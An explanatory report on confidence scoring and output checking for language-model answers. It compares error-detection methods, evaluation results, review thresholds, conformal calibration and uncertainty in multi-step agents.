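ProbabilityBench measures forecasts of uncertain events. It doesn't test whether a model assigns low confidence to a wrong answer about a composer's birth year, where the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than from a random adjustment. A good result on the benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence about confidence scores for factual answers.

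### Where the scores work, and the evidence on recent models

The failures above concern particular kinds of errors and questions. Semantic entropy needs no training, and on inconsistent errors its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 in all eight combinations Tan and colleagues tested. A system that catches most of a model's inconsistent errors is useful even if it misses the ones the model repeats.

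Results on ordinary trivia questions also remain good. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) tested seven Qwen and Gemma models on TriviaQA. Most standard scorers had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.90, and the paper's own method scored between 0.92 and 0.94. Perplexity beat semantic entropy for every model. By contrast, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming, and two agreement scorers did best overall. The results also depended on the type of task and on whether the model reasoned before answering, so neither study settles which scorer a developer should use.

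There is less evidence for commercial models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) included GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Some scorers were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones for GPT-5 mini than for the other models, possibly because its wording of the same answer varies more.

The widest comparison, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), covers only stated confidence. It tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.65 for GPT-5.4. On average, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied and professional subjects (0.75) and worst in formal reasoning and natural science (both about 0.66).

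AUROC can improve between model versions for different reasons. It rose from 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Opus 4.5, partly because the newer model was less confident about the errors it still made. It rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer Gemma model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had confidently gotten wrong, but it was almost as confident as the older one in its wrong answers to the rest. Its users will therefore see fewer errors but get little more warning of those that remain.

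Differences in accuracy can also obscure comparisons between models. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on *ConfidenceBench* with a Brier score of 0.103, Opus was right on 76% of the questions and Gemini on 83%. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy would have produced a score of 0.182 for Opus and 0.141 for Gemini. Opus's individual confidence scores therefore added more information about which answers were right, and Gemini matched its Brier score by getting more answers right.

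As models improve, these tests need more questions to collect enough wrong answers. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-5 made only about six errors on the 108 questions and GPT-4.1 mini only about four. Cacioli's results for single subject areas had a median of 20 errors, and half of their 95% confidence intervals were more than 0.2 wide.

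None of the studies described here tests agreement or token-probability scorers on GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. A developer who wants to use such scores with one of these models would have to test them on it. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, collecting 100 errors takes about 2,000 questions.

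## Checking the finished text, and how it differs from scoring confidence

A wrong answer that a model repeats every time usually gets a high confidence score. A check of the finished text can still catch the error, because it compares the text with evidence from outside the model. The table lists the main kinds of checks.

| Check | What it needs | What it returns | When it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
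| Reference grading | A known correct answer | Right, wrong or not attempted | Mostly during testing |
| Source comparison | The documents supplied with the question | Degree of support, often from 0 to 1 | Before or after release |
| Claim search | A search engine or database, and a model to judge the results | Supported, contradicted or inconclusive, for each claim | Before release if the user can wait, otherwise after |
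| Code tests | Test cases and a safe place to run the program | Pass or fail for each test | Before anyone uses the code |
| Harmful-content classifier | A policy, and a model that applies it | A score or label for each forbidden category | During or after generation |

### Grading against a reference answer

Most experiments on confidence scores use reference grading to label answers right or wrong. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label each short answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They left the last group out of their evaluation, which can greatly change the measured accuracy. Llama 3B Instruct got 29.5% of the SimpleQA questions right and 14.4% wrong, so it was right on 67% of the questions it attempted.

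A reference answer can be out of date or omit other good answers. It is also rarely available in live use, and if a company had one for a customer's question, it could send that instead of the model's answer.

### Comparing the answer with supplied sources

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. A source comparison tests whether those passages support the answer. Fadeeva and colleagues call a claim faithful if the passages entail it and factual if it is true, and a claim can be one without being the other.

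The check usually relies on a small model trained to judge whether the passages support the answer. The software gives this model the passages and either the whole answer or one claim at a time, and the model returns a number from 0 to 1. In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests, one such model, AlignScore, added 0.5 seconds to answers that took 2.2 seconds to generate. P(True), a confidence score, added 1.3 seconds, so checking the output isn't always slower than scoring confidence.

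A true claim fails a source comparison if the passages don't mention it. When Llama 3B Instruct wrote long answers to 76 questions, about 91% of its 1,782 claims were true, but the passages supported only 37%. More than half of the claims were therefore true but unsupported. The prompt asked for an equal mix of facts from the passages and from the model's own knowledge, so ordinary RAG answers should contain fewer such claims.

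False claims can also pass a comparison with sources. In their paper on UQLM, Bouchard and colleagues note that an answer may pass when it merely repeats the wording of the prompt. Suppose a user asks why a company closed its Leeds office, but the company never had one. An answer that begins "The company closed its Leeds office" agrees with the prompt but is false. A false claim can also pass if the source is wrong.

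### Splitting an answer into claims and searching for evidence

For questions that come without documents, a system can look for evidence itself. A language model first splits the answer into claims, as in claim-level scoring. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o, a sentence about photosynthesis becomes four claims, one each about sunlight, carbon dioxide, water and the production of oxygen. The system then runs a search for each claim, and a model compares the claim with the results.

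*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) contains typical instructions for both steps. A claim counts as supported only if the search results support all of it and contradict none of it. The judging model must also consider whether each link leads to a trustworthy source. The instructions for splitting an answer into claims exclude opinions, advice, speculation and anything inside code, so a reply that consists entirely of bad advice could produce an empty list of claims and go unchecked.

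Invented facts are hard to check with this method. Kang and colleagues distinguish statements that conflict with known facts from fabrications, which include claims that no available source can verify. The investment fund that Claude invented for "PGGB" is a fabrication. Nobody publishes a page denying that such a fund exists, so a search is likely to find nothing and the verdict will be "inconclusive". A true but obscure claim gets the same verdict, so the developer has to decide whether to release both kinds of claim or neither.

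Search-based verdicts can also be wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to label the 1,782 claims, and people rechecked the 359 it marked as false or unverifiable. The final percentages imply that only about 160 claims were false or unverifiable, so at least 200 of the flags were mistakes. The average answer had 23 claims, of which between two and three were true but flagged. A system that deleted every flagged claim would have removed more true claims than false or unverifiable ones. Newer search models may do better, but when about 90% of claims are true, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than correct flags.

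*The Geometry of Truth* (2025) lists other weaknesses of checking claims against a knowledge base. The knowledge base may not cover the subject or may lack recent facts, and the search may return the wrong passage. Each answer also requires several searches and model calls, which take time and cost money.

### Running code against tests

Generated programs allow a more direct check because they can be run. A test supplies an input and the expected output, and the program passes if its output matches the expected one. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) counted a Python or Java program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. For SQL, a language for querying databases, they compared the generated query's result with that of a reference query.

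Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of. A function that averages a list of numbers may pass on ten ordinary lists and crash on an empty one. Running a program also requires a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can't do damage. Sometimes it also requires a private database or other software that the developer doesn't have.

### Screening for harmful or forbidden content

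The simplest screen is a rule, such as a search for strings of digits that look like payment card numbers. A classifier handles less predictable wording. It takes the answer, often with the question, and returns a score for each category in a policy, such as threats or private information. If the threshold is 0.8 and an answer scores 0.93 for private information, the system blocks it.

Such classifiers can flag harmless text, such as a nurse's question about overdose limits, because it resembles a dangerous request, and they can miss harmful instructions written in coded language. The verdict also depends on the policy, so two companies can reach different decisions about the same text without either classifier making a mistake.

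A score of 0.93 here concerns the chance that the text breaks the policy, not whether the text is true. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes reliability (performing a task accurately and consistently) from responsibility (behaving in line with ethical principles and values such as privacy and fairness). Confidence scores concern reliability.

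### The difference is the evidence

The firm difference between scoring confidence and checking the finished text is the evidence they use, and the other differences in the table mostly follow from it. Kang and colleagues list as an advantage of uncertainty quantification that it gives a degree of certainty instead of only a yes-or-no verdict, but AlignScore and similar checking models also return numbers between 0 and 1. Both approaches can also run before anyone receives the answer.

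| | Confidence scores | Output-level checks |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The model's probabilities, activations, repeated answers or own judgment | A reference, source, search result, program run or policy |
| Resources | Access to the model, and sometimes to logprobs or graded answers | The evidence, and often another model to compare it with the text |
| Added delay | From almost none to several extra generations | From under a second to many searches |
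| Coverage | Any question, including ones with no published answer | Only what the evidence covers |
| Errors it suits | Mistakes on which the model wavers | Conflicts with the evidence, including mistakes the model repeats |

Some methods are called fact-checking even though their evidence is a model's own uncertainty. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) uses the term for methods that judge a claim, whoever wrote it, from a model's output probabilities or internal signals.

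Code provides a harder case. In *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), a model writes a program and also writes M tests for the same problem. Software runs the program in a sandbox and counts a crash or timeout as a failure. The score for program y is the share of tests it passes:

C(y) = (number of tests passed) / M

A program that passes seven of ten tests scores 0.7. The program is actually run, but the same model wrote both the program and the expected outputs. If the task is to sort names by surname and the model misreads it as sorting by first name, the program and the tests may both contain that mistake, and the score will then be 1. A crash is evidence from outside the model that something is wrong, while a pass mainly shows that two of the model's outputs agree. It therefore seems best to treat the score as a mix of these two kinds of evidence and to trust failures more than passes.

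Software can also run several sampled programs and compare what they do. If a task has only one correct output for each input, two programs that return different outputs can't both be right. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, identified about two thirds of incorrect programs this way, with no false alarms on the average task. *Code-MUE* (2026) also compares how programs behave when run, and reports correlations as strong as −0.98 between its uncertainty measure and correctness. Both methods run code but need no expected outputs. They rely on agreement among the model's own attempts, so they can't detect a mistake that all the attempts share.

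### Predicting test results without running the code

*Functional Entropy* measures how closely confidence scores can match test results without running the program. Bouchard and colleagues gave 1,711 programming problems to two GPT-4o models and three Gemini 2.5 models. For each problem, they generated one program at low randomness and ten more at temperature 1. They then used tests or reference queries to label the low-randomness program right or wrong.

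Ordinary semantic entropy did badly because it depends on an NLI model trained on sentences. Such a model can rate two programs as almost identical even if one uses ">" where the other uses "≥". On more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, the NLI model put all eleven programs in one group, so right and wrong programs got the same perfect score.

Functional entropy uses the same formula but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs for the same inputs. Minimum token negentropy takes the entropy of the most likely alternatives for each token, rescales it so that 1 means certainty, and uses the lowest value in the program as the score. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

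| Scorer | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Semantic entropy with an NLI model | 0.50–0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |

For Python, functional entropy is a useful substitute for tests, though it ranks about one in six pairs of right and wrong programs in the wrong order. For Java it is much weaker, and a score that needs only one program does nearly as well. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's rigid structure makes sampled programs too similar to be very informative.

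The highest SQL figure, 0.84, is for GPT-4o mini, which got only 21% of the queries right. Good ranking is of limited use when so many answers are wrong, and Bouchard and colleagues recommend choosing a better model in that case.

The language model that compares programs also makes mistakes. Bouchard and colleagues ran the programs to check its groupings and found that 93% to 97% of the groups with more than one program contained only programs that gave matching results. The model wrongly separated 10% to 18% of equivalent Python programs, which makes confidence scores too low but is less dangerous than grouping a wrong program with a right one. Functional equivalence is undecidable in general, so no method can correctly compare every pair of programs.

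The score is also fairly expensive. With GPT-4o, one Python program cost about $0.004, while ten more cost $0.036 and the comparisons added up to $0.010. Five samples gave most of the benefit. Running existing tests requires no extra model calls.

The experiment counts code as correct if it passes the tests, so it can't show whether the confidence score would catch bugs that the tests miss. Bouchard and colleagues still prefer running the code when good tests and a reliable environment are available. They recommend functional entropy when running the code is impractical, such as when a query is for a private database that the developer can't access.

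### Confidence scores when the model has documents

Retrieved documents can change a model's confidence without making its answer better. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) compared answers generated with no document, with an irrelevant one, and with a relevant one. One of their measures roughly counts the different meanings among ten sampled answers. For Llama 2 on one set of factual questions, it averaged 4.25 with no document, 2.28 with an irrelevant document and 1.17 with a relevant one. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 4.18 with no document to 1.08 with either kind of document.

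Mistral's answers were therefore as consistent when the document was useless as when it was useful. Repeated wrong answers or repeated refusals, such as "the document doesn't say", would have this effect. Whatever the cause, a threshold chosen when the system had no documents would pass far more answers once it began retrieving documents.

Soudani and colleagues argue that a good measure should show more uncertainty when a reliable document contradicts the answer. In their tests, measured uncertainty usually fell. When Llama 2 gave the same wrong answer before and after retrieval, the count of meanings fell from 2.45 to 1.34. They identified these cases by comparing the answers with references, so some documents may have been unhelpful without contradicting the answer.

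The effect is less uniform in models newer than Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 models on questions they answered correctly with or without documents. Relevant documents significantly raised the average log-probability of the tokens in 7 of 12 combinations of model and question set. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten irrelevant documents to ten retrieved ones lowered accuracy and certainty on two of three tasks. *URAG* tested irrelevant documents alongside retrieved ones, whereas Soudani and colleagues compared an irrelevant document with no document, so their seemingly opposite results are not directly comparable.

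One remedy is to adjust the confidence measure with a source comparison. Soudani and colleagues multiply the uncertainty U by a factor that depends on three numbers between 0 and 1:

U_new = (1.20 − 0.05e − 0.05r₁ − 0.90r₂) × U

Here e is how well the answers with and without documents agree, r₁ is how well the documents support the answer given without them, and r₂ is how well they support the answer given with them. If all three are 1, the factor is 0.20, so the uncertainty falls by 80%. If the two answers agree but the documents support neither, the factor is 1.15, so the uncertainty rises by 15%. With MiniCheck as the support model, this adjustment raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on questions from Google searches, from 0.73 to 0.80 on trivia, and from 0.64 to 0.72 on a third set. Almost all the weight is on r₂, so the gain comes mainly from outside evidence.

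Fadeeva and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence differently. They start from the fact that a claim is either faithful to the passages or not:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

AlignScore estimates the probability that a claim is faithful to the passages, and separate confidence scores estimate the chance that it is true if faithful and the chance that it is true if unfaithful. If these values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that the claim is true is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.75. An unsupported claim can still score well if the model is confident in it without the passages, which avoids the main fault of a plain source comparison.

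The table gives the AUROC for short answers that two small models wrote with five Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Fadeeva and colleagues calibrated the combined score on 200 graded questions from each set.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | AlignScore | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B Instruct, Google searches | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3B Instruct, PopQA | 0.776 | 0.566 | 0.763 |
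| Llama 3B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.801 | 0.631 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3B Instruct, SimpleQA | 0.863 | 0.645 | 0.877 |
| Falcon 3B Base, Google searches | 0.561 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Falcon 3B Base, PopQA | 0.718 | 0.639 | 0.781 |
| Falcon 3B Base, TriviaQA | 0.584 | 0.685 | 0.695 |
| Falcon 3B Base, SimpleQA | 0.685 | 0.748 | 0.776 |

Semantic entropy predicted errors better than the source comparison on every set of Llama's answers, but the source comparison did better on three of Falcon's four sets. Combining the two beat either one alone in seven of eight cases. However, another agreement scorer, which measures the average similarity of the sampled answers, beat the combination in three cases. Combining evidence therefore helped in these tests, but not by very much. AlignScore compared answers only with the retrieved passages, so the results don't show how well a fresh search would have done.

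### Four test cases

The table shows how four kinds of answer would typically fare. "Supplied source" means the documents in the prompt, if any, and "independent source" means a reliable reference that the model did not receive.

| Answer | Confidence score | Supplied source | Independent source | Harm classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, and the model wavers | Usually flags it | Flags it if the source covers the point | Flags it if the source covers the point | Passes it |
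| False, and the model repeats it | Usually passes it | Flags it if the source covers the point | Flags it if the source covers the point | Passes it |
| Faithful to a false source | Often passes it | Passes it | Flags it | Passes it unless the policy covers it |
| Accurate and confident, but harmful | Passes it | Passes it if the source contains it | Passes it | Usually flags it |

DeepSeek gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, all of them wrong. Agreement scoring flags these answers because they differ, so it needs no outside information. That is useful because many people's birthdays appear in no public source, and a search that found nothing would return only "inconclusive".

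*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* describes a model that answered each difficult medical question five times. Agreement among the five answers was almost useless as a sign of correctness, because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Its stated confidence was slightly misleading, since it tended to be higher for wrong answers. Retrieving documents for every question improved accuracy more than retrieving them only when confidence was low. Checking an answer against a textbook or drug database could expose a repeated mistake, but an open web search might not if the error is common.

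An answer can match its source and still be wrong if the source is wrong. Suppose a misprinted leaflet gives a maximum daily dose of 400 mg instead of 40 mg, and a chatbot copies the figure. The answer passes a comparison with the source because the leaflet supports it, and it may also get a high confidence score. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 and found that the models tended to express wrong answers more confidently with misleading documents than with clean ones.

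Fadeeva and colleagues tested this case by having GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. They measured the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting answers by their score is no better than rejecting them at random, and 1 if it removes all the wrong answers first. AlignScore's ratio fell from 0.21 with the original passages to −0.03 with the altered ones, no better than random. Semantic entropy still had a ratio of 0.45. That may be because the altered passages conflicted with the unaltered ones and made the answers vary, which wouldn't happen with a single misprinted leaflet.

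The model's own knowledge can help in this case. Fadeeva and colleagues also removed the passages from the prompt and recalculated the probability of the same answer. A low probability suggests that the answer depends on the passages and conflicts with what the model learned in training. The ratio for this score rose from 0.25 with the original passages to 0.41 with the altered ones. The score would not help with a new drug that the model knows nothing about, but an independent source would.

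An answer can be accurate and confident but still harmful. Suppose a chatbot correctly gives a stranger a private person's home address. The model's confidence score may be high, and a search would confirm the address, but more evidence that the answer is true doesn't make it safer to release. Only a check against a privacy policy addresses the problem.

Computer programs can be harmful in the same way. Bouchard and colleagues warn that code with low functional entropy may still contain security flaws. For example, eleven programs might all insert a user's text directly into a database command. They could produce the same outputs and pass every ordinary test, yet still let an attacker read or delete the data. Finding the flaw requires a security test or a reviewer who looks for it.

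A false answer can also pass a harm classifier. GPT-5's answer "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" is false, but it contains nothing harmful to block. Some answers, such as the wrong drug dose, are both false and dangerous, but a classifier that looks for forbidden subjects may miss the error. A system that has to prevent both false and harmful answers needs a separate check for each.

### The case for each approach

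The main argument for confidence scores is that they work when there is nothing to check an answer against. Kang and colleagues emphasise that the scores don't depend on the internet or a second model, although many agreement scorers use a second model to compare answers. Confidence scores also apply to almost any factual question. A company's support system may receive thousands of questions that its documents only partly answer, and a confidence score gives some information about the answer to each one.

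In the UQLM paper, Bouchard and colleagues add that web searches cause delays, can introduce errors from unreliable pages, and don't measure the uncertainty in the model's output. The concern about errors is serious. A page may be outdated or false, and Fadeeva and colleagues' rechecked labels show that a model can misjudge a true claim even with web search. A developer can reduce the risk from bad pages by searching a curated collection instead of the open web, though the collection will cover fewer subjects.

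More sampling can't expose a mistake that the model repeats. Only evidence from outside the model can show that such an answer is wrong, so it is an advantage here that a search doesn't measure the model's uncertainty. This argument is weakest for popular misconceptions, because the pages a search finds may resemble the ones the model learned from.

In an invented example, a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, 60 are wavering errors and 40 are repeated errors. A confidence score catches 80% of the wavering errors and none of the repeated ones, while a search catches 70% of each kind. The score alone leaves 52 errors and the search alone leaves 30. If the search is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the score caught it, using both leaves about 16.

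Using both checks produces more false alarms than using either alone. If the score wrongly flags 10% of right answers and the search wrongly flags 12%, together they hold back about 187 of the 900 right answers, again assuming that their mistakes are unrelated. Running the search only on low-scoring answers would avoid most of the searches but would miss all 40 repeated errors.

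## Acting on a score before the answer is released

A confidence score can prevent harm only if it arrives before the outcome is fixed. Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant to refund a duplicate charge. The assistant looks up the account, issues the refund and writes a reply. The table shows where a score could change the outcome.

| Moment | Evidence for the score | What the system can still change |
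|---|---|---|
| Before writing | The question | Which model answers, or whether any model does |
| During generation | The text so far | Whether to continue, restart or stop |
| Before an action | The proposed refund and the steps leading to it | Whether the refund goes ahead |
| Before release | The finished reply, and perhaps further samples | The reply |
| After release | The reply and any complaint | Later replies only |

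Early scores save the most computation but are based on the least evidence. A system that uses a probe to score each token can stop a reply partway, but many chat interfaces display text as the model generates it, so the customer may already have read a false sentence. To keep doubtful replies from being shown, the system has to hold back the text until the score is ready, which makes the customer wait longer for the first word.

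The refund needs its own score, because the assistant could refund the wrong order and then describe accurately what it had done. A high score for the reply would not rule out that mistake. The shop can correct a wrong reply later, but a payment may be hard to reverse, so the refund's score has to be checked before the assistant calls the payment system.

Offline grading and later audits come too late to help the current customer, but they help future customers by showing how often the assistant is wrong and where the threshold should be. Some companies combine an audit with a live threshold. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes teams that have an LLM judge score each response, send low-confidence cases to experts, and check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. In its survey, 74% of respondents relied on people to verify outputs.

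### What a system can do with a doubtful answer

The simplest response to a low score is to abstain. Models already do this to some extent on their own. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o first answered four-option questions with no way to abstain and got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, its calibrated confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other factors tested.

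A model that abstains on its own may do so more or less often than the user wants. Someone practising for a quiz may want a guess, while a pharmacist would not. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) says that training methods that reward abstention usually fix a single level of risk tolerance. An earlier attempt to make models follow a target stated in the prompt did not change their behaviour when the target changed, according to the paper, which proposes a training method to fix this. A threshold outside the model avoids the problem because a developer can change it for each use without retraining.

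Hedging keeps the answer but adds a warning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which hedging made users less likely to accept answers but no more accurate, which suggests that they rejected good answers along with bad ones. Kalai and colleagues also mention leaving out doubtful details and asking the user a question, which suits ambiguous requests such as the one about the Eagles' Super Bowl.

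The system can also generate a second answer, but this is worthwhile only if better drafts tend to score higher, and it won't help with an error that the model repeats. Retrieving documents adds outside evidence, but a low score is not always a good reason to retrieve them, as in the medical test described in the previous section.

Passing the question to a stronger model or a person costs more, and either may also struggle with the doubtful cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study in which people were more likely to follow recommendations with high confidence scores, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A specialist reviewer should do better than a typical user, but a developer should measure how often reviewers correct the answers they receive.

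### Deriving the threshold from costs

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests should tell a model how confident it has to be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the target confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

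This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the target. The penalty for an error is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 and 9 points when t is 0.9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but that would set the threshold at two thirds.)

A developer can use the formula in reverse to calculate the threshold from the penalty. If one wrong answer does as much harm as four right answers do good, the penalty is 4 and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8.

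Sending doubtful answers to a reviewer changes the calculation. Let r be the cost of a review and m the cost of an error that reaches the user, and suppose the reviewer corrects every error. Releasing an answer without review costs (1 − p) × m on average, so release is cheaper when

p > 1 − r/m

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $50, the system should release an answer without review only if its probability of being correct is above 1 − 2/50, or 0.96. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, each review is worth less, and the threshold falls to 1 − 2/(0.8 × 50), or 0.95. Both calculations require calibrated probabilities.

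In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether posts and videos broke a content moderation policy. They trained a classifier on token probabilities, stated confidence and similar signals to predict which verdicts were wrong, and sent the verdicts it flagged to human moderators. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error. For GPT-4o mini's verdicts on text posts, using the classifier instead of the best simple score cut the reported cost from $132 to $38 and the number of reviews from 331 to 148.

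The reduction in reviews is real, but the paper's cost formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It subtracts the error's cost as a saving and also leaves it out of the cost of missed errors. The published figures imply that both methods caught about 100 of the 150 errors. If each error's cost is counted only once, the classifier's decisions cost about $123 and the simple score's about $219, while trusting every verdict without review costs $127. The classifier is much better than the simple score but barely better than having no reviewers. At these prices, a review pays for itself only if the verdict has at least a 64% chance of being wrong.

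### A thousand answers and a hundred reviews

The number of reviewers often limits how many answers can be checked, whatever the ideal threshold. The invented system from the previous section gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, 60 are wavering errors and 40 are errors that the model repeats. Suppose its reviewers can check 100 answers and correct every error they see, and the 100 lowest-scoring answers contain 40 of the wavering errors.

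| How the system chooses 100 answers | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers reviewed | Error rate among the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10% |
| Lowest confidence scores | 40 | 60 | 60 | 6.7% |
| Perfect scores | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With the scores, reviewers catch four times as many errors per review, but most errors still reach users, including all 40 that the model repeats. Each additional reviewer catches fewer errors than the last. If the next 100 answers reviewed contain 12 errors and each review costs $5, catching an error costs $12.50 in the first hundred and about $42 in the second.

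Requests also arrive one at a time, so the system can't wait until the end of the day to find the 100 lowest scores. It can instead set the cutoff for review at the score below which 10% of last week's answers fell. If a product recall then brings in harder questions, more answers will fall below the cutoff than reviewers can check, and the company will have to make customers wait or release answers that it would normally review.

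Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured this trade-off on 10,705 answers from a small Gemma model, of which 81% were right. They trained a linear probe on the model's last hidden state and looked for the threshold at which 95% of the released answers were right. At that threshold, out of every 1,000 answers, the system would release 621, about 31 of them wrong, and send 379 to reviewers, about 160 of them wrong. A team that could review only 100 per 1,000 answers couldn't meet the 95% target, and even a 90% target would require 145 reviews.

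At the 95% accuracy target, only 15.4% of the answers could be released using the geometric mean of token probabilities, and none using the model's stated confidence. The AUROCs were much closer, at 0.88 for the probe and 0.80 for token probabilities. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but the share of answers that can be released at a strict accuracy target depends on how many errors are among the highest-scoring answers. Someone choosing a scorer for release decisions should therefore compare how many answers could be released with each one at the required accuracy.

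About 98% of these questions came with a passage containing the answer, which is an easy setting. On 164 questions about popular misconceptions, the probe's AUROC was only 0.62. On six other question sets, where the model was right 65% of the time, the probe could release 20.7% of the answers at 95% accuracy, using a new threshold chosen on those same answers. No other scorer could release more than 0.4%.

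Two models with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence score, and a clinician could take over the doubtful cases. Without help, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, so a hospital that chose between them by accuracy alone would have had about a third more cases to review.

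### Conformal methods

A threshold that gave the right accuracy on graded answers may do worse on new ones, because the developer chose it to fit the graded ones. Alves and Vermeersch set a threshold for 97% accuracy on one of their weaker classifiers, but accuracy was only 94.2% on answers they had not used to choose it, so the error rate was nearly twice what they intended.

Conformal methods add a margin to allow for this. The developer picks a tolerance α, grades n answers, and counts the wrong answers that each possible threshold would release. If that number is k, the developer uses the lowest threshold for which

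(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 graded answers and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold can release at most 24 wrong answers. Adding one new answer could raise that number to 25. If the new answer is equally likely to be any of the 501, its chance of being one of those released errors is at most 25/501, which is just under 5%. This holds for any model and any scorer, though a poor scorer will release very few answers.

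The symmetry holds only if new cases come from the same mix as the graded ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Harder questions, a new model version or a different group of users can all break it. The guarantee also applies only to the average across all requests. Suppose 90% of requests are about billing and 10% are about tax, and the system releases wrong answers to 2% of the billing requests and 32% of the tax requests. The overall rate is 5%, which greatly understates the risk for someone with a tax question.

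The rule above limits released errors as a share of all the system's answers, including those it withholds. If the system releases only 10% of its answers, a 5% limit would allow half of the released ones to be wrong. Karimi and colleagues aim to limit the error rate among the answers the system accepts, which is what a user would care about. The cut-off of 0.58 in their example about Sydney and Canberra represents one calibrated this way on earlier geography questions.

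*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that sends doubtful answers to more expensive models and aims to let through inadequate answers in no more than 5% of cases. With 500 graded examples for each task and model, the measured rate was 4.2%, but it rose to 8.1% when the subject area changed. These measurements are better evidence than the paper's formal guarantee, because the rule, as Guo and colleagues describe it, chooses a threshold that about 95% of the adequate answers pass, which doesn't by itself limit how many inadequate ones pass.

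### Scores for agents

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search engines or payment systems. The record of its steps is called a trajectory. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) classify research on agents' uncertainty by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating it, and the stage of the agent's work where it arises, such as planning, tool use or memory. The source matters because examining the model's probabilities will not reveal a problem that comes from outside the model, such as a tool returning an outdated price.

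They also show that good scores for single steps don't combine into a good score for the whole task. Suppose each task has two steps, and the agent gets each step right 80% of the time and gives it a score of 0.8. The agent completes 80% of tasks if both steps always fail on the same tasks, but only 60% if they never do. Multiplying the scores gives 0.64, which is right only if the failures are unrelated. Over 50 steps with scores of 0.99, the true completion rate could be anywhere from 50% to 99%.

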